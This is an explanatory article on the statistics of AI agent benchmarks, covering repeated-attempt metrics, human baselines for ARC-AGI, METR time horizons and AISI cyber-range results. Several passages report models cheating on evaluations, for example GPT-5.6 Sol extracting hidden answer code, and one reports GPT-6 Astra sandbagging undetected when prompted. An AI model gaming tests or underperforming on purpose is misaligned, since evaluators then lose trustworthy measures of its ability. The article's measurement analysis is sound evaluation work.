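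"Always passed" describes only these 20 attempts. Passing all 20 attempts at a single task shows with 95% confidence that the success rate on that task is at least 86%, and failing all 20 shows with the same confidence that it is at most 14%.

For most of the models, the published pass^20 is higher than the share of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts, because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed pass rate to the power of 20. They used this shortcut because counting sets of attempts gives zero for every task with even one failure. Kimi-K3's published pass^20 is 17.6%, but it passed all 20 attempts on 13.4% of the tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, the corresponding figures are 10.93% and 7.5%.

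An overall average can also be far from the success rate in a particular category of task. Grok-4.3 passed 14.4% of all attempts, but 43.9% of those in retail and 1.8% of those in bank support. A bank that relied on the overall figure would expect eight times as many successes as it would get.

The extra training that raised Qwen3.8-27B's average in every business setting didn't help on every task. Milletarì and Kundu found that the observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are due to chance, but 164 tasks had a statistically significant rise or fall, and chance alone would produce about 25 such results. A company that depends on one kind of request should therefore retest it after an upgrade, even if the average has risen.

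### Attempts that share a hidden condition

Success rates can also vary within one task because of conditions that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent books tickets on a website that works on 80% of days. The agent succeeds always and only when the site works, so its success rate is 80%.

| Five attempts | All five pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| On five separate days | 33% | 99.97% |
| All on the same day | 80% | 80% |

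The inequality applies to this case if p is the success rate under one condition and the average is taken over conditions instead of tasks. Attempts that share a condition are more likely than independent attempts to all pass or all fail. A customer whose attempt fails gains nothing by trying again an hour later. An evaluator who runs all the attempts in one afternoon sees a success rate of either 100% or 0%, however many attempts they run.

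Milletarì and Kundu use covariance, which measures how far two results tend to rise and fall together, to describe the link between attempts. If two attempts have the same unknown success rate and are independent once that rate is known, their covariance still equals the variance of the rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's steps as a chain of random moves, lists independent attempts under identical conditions as an assumption behind pass@k and pass^k.

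Thinkingbox-Bench has a shared condition of this kind because the program that plays the customer always opens with the same message, even though it words its later replies differently each time. Twenty passes therefore show that the agent can handle that opening, but it might fail if another customer phrased the request differently. An evaluator could check this by writing several openings for each task and comparing their pass rates.

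### Ten agents that together solve 91%

Each of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified solves between 76% and 80% of the 500 problems. According to Dong, Zhan and Hu, 91% of the problems are solved by at least one of the ten. These problems are called the *union* of the agents' successes.

Together, the agents solve fewer problems than their individual scores might suggest. If ten agents each had an independent 78% chance of solving each problem, together they would miss almost none. These agents together miss 9% because they tend to fail on the same problems. They also tend to succeed on the same ones. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, ten leading agents all solved the same 57% of the problems.

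The top agents are statistically tied, and one possible reason is that they have already solved every solvable problem. Dong, Zhan and Hu use the 91% union to rule this out, because each agent still misses some solvable problems.

A user without the hidden tests has to choose among the ten patches, as with repeated attempts by one agent. Choosing at random gives the average score of about 78%, so a user won't necessarily get 91% of the problems solved.

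The union of agents' successes counts a problem as solved if at least one agent is marked as passing it. A single wrong pass is therefore enough, so wrong passes accumulate across agents as they do across repeated attempts. Adding an agent can raise the union but never lower it, so the union for thirty agents isn't comparable with the union for ten.

A union helped to expose a weakness in ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first competition, held in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute force, searching through huge numbers of short programs for one that fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues inferred that nearly half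 of the tasks might be open to such methods and so were poor tests of reasoning. A union suits this inference because the inference is about the tasks. As a forecast for a single system, 49% would have been far too optimistic, since the best score was still about 34% in early 2024, before the top entry in that year's competition reached 55.5%.

### Random seeds

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem before language model agents existed. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance events in training, such as the agent's starting values. Training one algorithm with ten seeds produces ten different agents. In the 2010s, papers often reported only a few seeds, and sometimes only the best ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that ran one algorithm with ten seeds and identical settings, then split the runs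 into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

Suppose 30% of seeds lead to an agent that solves a task. A developer who tries ten seeds has a 97% chance of getting at least one such agent. If they need only one, that is good enough, because they can confirm its result with new attempts and discard the rest. But reporting that the algorithm solves the task would be misleading, because someone who trains it once has a 70% chance of failure.

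An average over seeds can misrepresent the individual models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the small models formed one cluster that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, so their average described hardly any of them. Reporting the result for each seed avoids this problem.

### Populations of evolved agents

Some developers now let agents rewrite their own harness and keep the versions that score well. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, compared two ways of doing this. Both keep the model fixed and create two new versions of the agent in each of ten generations. The older method, GEA, bases each change on the records of a few versions selected as parents. Their own method, PCE, also draws on a comparison of the records of all versions so far. They evolved the agents on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified and, separately, on 60 from Polyglot,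 a set of coding exercises in six programming languages. The table averages two runs of each method on SWE-bench Verified and three on Polyglot.

| | Solved by at least one version | Solved by the best version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GEA | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, PCE | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, GEA | 100% | 85.6% |
| Polyglot, PCE | 100% | 99.4% |

On Polyglot, PCE and GEA both produced populations whose agents together solved all 60 problems. A single PCE agent solved all 60 in two of the three runs, while the best GEA agent missed about nine on average. The combined score is the same for both methods, so it can't be used to judge how good the best agent is.

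An agent with a perfect score may score lower when retested. Yan and colleagues reran the PCE agent that had solved all 60 Polyglot problems five more times. It averaged 96.0%, solving every problem at least once but only 88.3% of them every time. An agent chosen for the highest of many scores has often been lucky, so a lower score on retesting is normal. GEA's chosen agent, however, first scored 90.0% and averaged 92.0% when retested.

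The gap between a population and its best member can still help a developer. If some versions solve a problem and others don't, comparing their records may show what to change. In one case, PCE detected that many versions had submitted empty patches for the same Django problem, and it added a check that a patch existed before the agent finished. On the full test sets, which include problems not used in the evolution, PCE's agents scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.9% for GEA's, and 96.7% on Polyglot, compared with 90.8%.

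### What "humans can solve it" means

A claim that humans can solve a task may mean that at least one person on a panel solved it, that a typical person can, or that everyone can. The ARC-AGI benchmarks aim to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and their human reference has changed between versions.

For ARC-AGI-1, individual scores on the private tasks come from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each public task to about ten people recruited online, with three tries each. 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person, and over 90% by at least three. *H-ARC* concludes that among ten random people, at least one will be able to solve any given ARC task, and adds that a panel of 1,000 would probably do even better. A larger panel would do better even if its members were no more skilled, because only one of them has to succeed. If each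 person independently has a 20% chance of solving a task, there is an 89% chance that someone in a panel of ten solves it, and near certainty that someone in a panel of 100 does.

Chollet and colleagues made the panel rule official in ARC-AGI-2. They tested 407 members of the public and kept a task only if at least two people had solved part or all of it within their first two tries. Most tasks have one test grid, but a task with two could qualify even if nobody solved both. By this standard, humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results were grouped by task.

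Even those figures are probably a little high, because the rule removed tasks on which people had done badly, though not all the hard ones. If ten people try a task that only 30% of people can solve, there is an 85% chance that at least two succeed.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 100% therefore means something different from the 98% for ARC-AGI-1. Its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set used for the leaderboard. The study couldn't have found such a person, since participants attempted an average of 26 test grids per session. At a 75% success rate, a person would solve about 90 of the 120 tasks.

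### The panel behind ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, called environments, that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an environment was eligible only if at least two people, out of about ten who tried, had completed all its levels on first sight. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the number of people who solved each of the 25 public environments ranged from 2 out of 14 to 10 out of 10. As a group, people therefore solved every public environment, even though most of those who tried the one with the lowest success rate did not solve it.

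| Meaning of "humans can solve it" | Environments that qualify |
|---|---|
| At least two people solved it | 25 of 25 |
| More than half of the people solved it | 6 of 25 |
| Everyone who tried solved it | 1 of 25 |

Altogether, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The private environments are harder, so the rate there is probably lower.

These counts also don't show how ability is spread among people. In one hypothetical panel of ten, two people solve every environment and the other eight solve none. In another, each person solves a fifth of the environments, and exactly two people solve each one. Both panels average 20% and meet ARC's rule on every environment, but only the first includes anyone who can solve the whole benchmark.

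*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all the environments and that the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. This compares a panel of people with individual AI systems. It also compares two kinds of score, because the human figure counts completed environments and the AI figure depends on the number of actions taken. The gap was still real, since a typical person completed about 42% of the public environments. But an AI system that completed 70% of them would have fallen short of the human figure while doing better than most of the people tested. To compare on equal terms, an evaluator could give an agent ten fresh attempts at each environment and count the environments it completes at least twice.

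### A median of the people who finished

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent on each level by comparing its number of actions with the median number for human players. The score is the human number divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the median gets a small bonus. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number but replaced it with the median because a lucky early choice could decide who came second.

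The median covers only people who completed the level. If four or five of ten people complete it, the reference is the third-best of those who did, so seven of the ten were slower or never finished. The reference person can also change from level to level. Someone whose speed varied around the median would beat it on about half of the levels, so matching it on every level takes more than typical ability.

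AI systems have since passed this reference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a private set with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Since many people never finished the harder levels, its lead over everyone who tried them is probably larger than this comparison suggests. Comparing it with the median doesn't show whether it beat the best person on each level.

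Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored ALE-Bench as pass or fail, setting the threshold at the median contestant's result in each of 40 programming contests. This median represents a typical person, but only among people who enter such contests. Five models reached it in 39 contests. A contestant of average ability would be above the median in about 20, so these models are far better than the median contestant. When the researchers used the winner's result as the threshold instead, 73% of the models released in 2026 scored zero in all 40 contests. Both thresholds are "human level", but one represents a typical contestant and the other the best, so a report should specify which one it uses.

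### When the group is what matters

A group-level criterion is right when only the combined result matters. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs one correct proof and doesn't care which of ten agents found it. A defender who wants to know whether any available agent can break into a network also needs the combined result, because one successful attacker is enough. ARC's two-person rule works well for its main purpose, confirming that people can solve each puzzle without training.

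An average is appropriate when the total number of successes is what matters. A publisher that uses an agent to label a million old photographs, and can tolerate some errors, mainly needs to know how many labels will be right. But if the errors all fall on photographs from one country, the average overstates the accuracy of the labels for people who search those photographs.

Sometimes a group succeeds only if every member does. If five agents each handle one stage of an insurance claim and a mistake at any stage ruins it, the group's success rate is the share of claims on which all five stages succeed. When each stage succeeds 90% of the time, that share is 59% if failures are independent and 90% if they always fall on the same claims. Finding the actual rate requires testing the system on complete claims.

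When a team submits ten patches to a program that picks one, the team and the program together are a single agent. The evaluator should score the chosen patch and count the cost of all ten. A system built this way from the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified could solve at most 91% of the problems, and it could do worse than its best member alone if the program picks poorly.

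## Success rates on tasks of increasing length

A benchmark's overall pass rate depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. Evaluators can instead order the tasks by difficulty and report the difficulty at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. Opticians similarly report the smallest line of letters a person can read.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to place models as different as GPT-2 and o3 on one scale.

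### From human times to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a set called HCAST, were software tasks that take 1 minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

Kwa and colleagues first paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The geometric mean suits a scale on which doublings matter, because one very slow person affects it less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

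The next step is to score each agent attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks already have a yes-or-no result. For HCAST tasks with a continuous score, the pass threshold is the target score that the human professionals were trying to reach. For RE-Bench tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so many of them would have failed.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's results:

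P(pass) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when x is 0. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is 0 and the agent passes half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

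The fit gives less weight to related tasks. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine variations on one problem together count as much as three unrelated problems.

### An example with a slope of 0.6

The average slope on METR's original tasks was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours has these success rates:

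| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon, set σ(x) = 0.8. This gives x = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to x, so it takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 halvings to get there. Since 2²·³¹ is about 5, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. The general formula for a success rate q is

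horizon at q = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

It gives horizons of about 9 minutes at 90% success and 36 seconds at 99%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is consistent with a slope near 0.6.

The slope can matter as much as the horizon. A second agent with the same two-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, more than double the first agent's. With a slope of 0.25, the 80% horizon would be under three minutes, but the agent would pass 38% of eight-hour tasks. When the slope is that low, task length only weakly predicts success. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25.

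### What a 50% horizon asserts

A two-hour horizon at 50% means a predicted average success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks like those in the suite, but success rates on individual tasks can differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, gives figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited retries and a perfect check of each attempt, it should therefore finish roughly two thirds of such tasks.

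The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining small jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

METR uses a 50% success rate partly because the task length at which agents reach it takes the least data to estimate. A user who can't check the work may care more about a 99% success rate, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. For example, if 2% of the tasks reject every correct answer, no agent can pass 99% of them.

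### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues published their first results in March 2025 and later added newer models. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across the frontier models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029.

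Progress since then has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 on METR's current fit, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new results fell within the models' earlier confidence intervals.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she had called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

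METR updated the suite again in November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, it would have taken until autumn 2027 to grow from 110 minutes to 40 hours.

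### When a model outruns the longest tasks

The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a shortage of long tasks. If a suite's longest tasks were ten problems of eight hours each, and the slope were fixed at 0.6, an agent that passed seven of the ten would have an estimated horizon of 21 hours. The estimate would rise to 40 hours with eight passes and 101 hours with nine. If the agent passed all ten, these tasks would put no upper limit on its horizon.

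When METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The suite had few long tasks, and Cotra notes that the human completion times for these were more often guesses. Agents also seem to cheat more on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the attempts scored as passes to be illegitimate.

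When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends on how the evaluator treats these attempts. In the table, the first and last results come from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the middle result comes from R&D World, and the first interval comes from Tabbit (2026).

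| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as passes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left several long tasks without any data, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. The first treatment makes the most sense for someone who wants the work done within the rules, because an attempt that cheats hasn't done that. But it may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

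The trend is more reliable than any single horizon because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models. If the suite's four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated, and the rate of growth hardly changes. This argument is weaker when only the newest models reach the long tasks, because faults in those tasks then affect only those models' horizons.

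*How to game the METR plot* raises a more radical objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. This is partly right. If a suite has ten tasks for every doubling of length, an agent that passes ten more tasks than its predecessor has about twice the horizon, so a steady rise in the number of passes becomes exponential growth in hours. The choice of scale therefore explains the shape of the trend, but not why each generation of models kept passing more tasks, or how quickly the number rose.

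### Repeated attempts at longer tasks

A falling success rate affects people more when they need the agent to pass every time. The table is for the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, on the assumption that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for it.

| Task length | One attempt passes | Three attempts all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 63% |
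| 2 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 1% |

This agent would look dependable on a benchmark of one-minute tasks. In practice, the values in the last column would fall less steeply because success rates differ between tasks of the same length.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-source models for this effect. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

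In one study of ten models, reliability over repeated attempts fell faster than task length alone would suggest, and in ways that single attempts at short tasks don't reveal. Some models moved several ranks between the 5-to-30-minute tasks and the longest ones, so a company that chose a model by its results on short tasks could choose badly for long ones. A harness that gave the models a memory of earlier steps didn't help any of them on long tasks, and it made some worse.

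The decline also depended on the kind of work. In software engineering, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These figures measure how much of a task an average attempt completes, so they are evidence that long software tasks are harder, but they don't directly measure whether repeated attempts produce similar results.

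Khanal and colleagues also compared the variance in success rates across long tasks with that across short tasks. For the strongest models, the variance was at least 2.37 times as high on long tasks, while for weaker models the ratio was at most 1.26. They call this counterintuitive, but much of it could arise because the variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. This limit rises from about 0.05 to 0.25 for a strong model that averages 95% on short tasks and 50% on long ones, but falls from 0.25 to about 0.05 for a weak model that goes from 50% to 5%.

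The paper's task lengths are rougher than METR's because they are based on estimated human times, and the researchers checked only a sample of these against their own. Three attempts per task are also too few to show much about consistency on any one task. The ranking changes are the most useful result for a buyer, who can check them by running a few candidate models repeatedly on tasks as long as the real work.

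### Does human time measure difficulty?

Human time can predict an agent's success only so far as the same things make a task slow for people and hard for the agent. Multiplying 12,345,678 by 87,654,321 on paper, for example, takes a person several minutes, but a computer can do it almost instantly. Human time was quite a good predictor on METR's original suite, where its logarithm explained about 83% of the variation in the tasks' average success rates across models. Tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty.

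Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR's formula assumes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

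Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Such a scale is needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. This is a strong argument against reading a doubled time horizon as "twice as capable". It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a model now passes half of the eight-hour tasks in a suite when its predecessor passed half of the four-hour ones. Fithian keeps the time horizon and recommends publishing it with plots that show how well the time humans take matches difficulty for AI.

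The human times also contain errors. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the task lengths exclude the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this and other uncertainties included in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend itself could be wrong.

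A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the job. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few repairs to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, though an experienced colleague might finish it in 20 minutes.

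### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, missing information and results that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. At a given length, agents did worse on the messier tasks. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. The comparison is limited because even the messiest of these tasks had automatic scoring. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when the scoring considered the quality of the work as a whole.

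Newer tests show the same gap. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for its employees.

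In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI to calculate that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The extrapolations convert models' scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, which may account for some of the gap. Some may also come from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies' figures refer to staff who know the projects well, the contractor effect alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18.

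Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which is a more serious challenge to METR's trend than a constant gap would be. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would only delay the date at which agents can do a given piece of real work by about a year and a half (five doublings). If the gap is growing, the delay has no fixed length, and progress on clean tasks can't be used to predict when agents will manage messy ones. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether the gap is constant or growing.

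## When results count as a demonstrated capability

Some decisions depend on whether a model has a particular ability. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks, its developer may have to delay the release or restrict who can use it. Concluding that a model has such an ability takes far less evidence than concluding that it doesn't.

### Three claims and their criteria

An agent can do a task if at least one attempt in some realistic setup succeeds, so one valid success is enough to prove that it can. Failures make it more likely that the agent can't do the task, but they never prove it, because that claim covers every realistic setup and every attempt, including the ones nobody has run.

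A success is valid if the grader scored it correctly, the agent followed the rules, and the claim discloses any help the agent had. Evaluators can't assume these conditions hold. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But successes on very hard tasks are usually rare enough for a person to check each one.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because an agent that has the ability may still fail through bad luck, a lack of the right tools, too little time or too little effort.

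Bad luck is the easiest explanation to exclude, since 299 straight failures rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. That may not be enough if an attacker can easily retry. If an attacker is to have at most a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 5,800 straight failures.

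More attempts don't correct for poor equipment. Let r be the agent's success rate in the best setup that anyone could realistically give it, and suppose the test setup achieves only a share e of that rate. After n failures, the rate in the test is at most about 3/n, so

r ≤ 3 / (n × e)

With 300 failures, r is at most 1% if the test setup is as good as any (e = 1) and at most 10% if e is 0.1. If the setup makes success impossible, e is 0 and no number of failures puts a limit on r.

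The same formula covers an agent that fails on purpose (*sandbagging*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This isn't evidence that the model sandbags unprompted, but it does mean that a developer can't infer that e is close to 1 just because its monitoring detected no sandbagging.

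Since directly proving that an agent can't do something takes so much testing, developers often test something easier. If anyone who could do a researcher's whole job could also do a certain one-day task, an agent that can't do the one-day task can't do the job. An agent that could do the job should pass the one-day task often, so fewer attempts are necessary. If it would pass at least half the time, five straight failures are enough to conclude that an agent can't do the job. But an agent that passes the one-day task may still be unable to do the job.

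To certify an agent for reliable use, the evaluator has to show that its success rate is above a required level on tasks like those users will give it, with the tools, safeguards and budget they will have.

| Claim | Criterion | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do it | At least one pass that a person has checked | Any realistic one |
| The agent can't do it | No passes in enough attempts to exclude the lowest rate that matters (299 for 1%) | The strongest that anyone could realistically use |
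| The agent does it reliably | Enough passes to put the rate above the requirement (59 in a row for 95%) | The one that users will have |

Many results meet none of these criteria. For example, twenty failures in twenty attempts don't demonstrate the ability and are too few to rule it out.

### Three completions in ten, then six

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of this Anthropic model was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

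One success would have been enough to show that the model can complete the task. Three successes in ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of how often it succeeds, with an exact 95% interval from 7% to 65%. The average of 22 steps is also a little misleading, because the three full attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6.

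AISI then tested a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small counts, supports a more cautious conclusion than the apparent doubling suggests.

Suppose the two versions are equally good. The twenty attempts include nine completions, and every way of dividing the twenty into two groups of ten is equally likely. There are (20 choose 10) = 184,756 ways. The number that give the earlier version three completions or fewer is

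(9 choose 3)(11 choose 7) + (9 choose 2)(11 choose 8) + (9 choose 1)(11 choose 9) + (11 choose 10) = 27,720 + 5,940 + 495 + 11 = 34,166

This is 18.5% of the total. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 37% of the time. The later version would have needed nine completions for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs 40 to 50 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

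The later version is probably better, but these two counts are only part of the evidence. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Those completions show that it can finish that range, though the earlier version might also have done so with more attempts.

The earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower also shows that failing a test may reveal little about the ability it is meant to measure. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before those systems. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

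The models succeeded on ranges with no active defenders, where they started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Twelve of twelve on a harder network

To help answer this, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

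| Model | Completed runs | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

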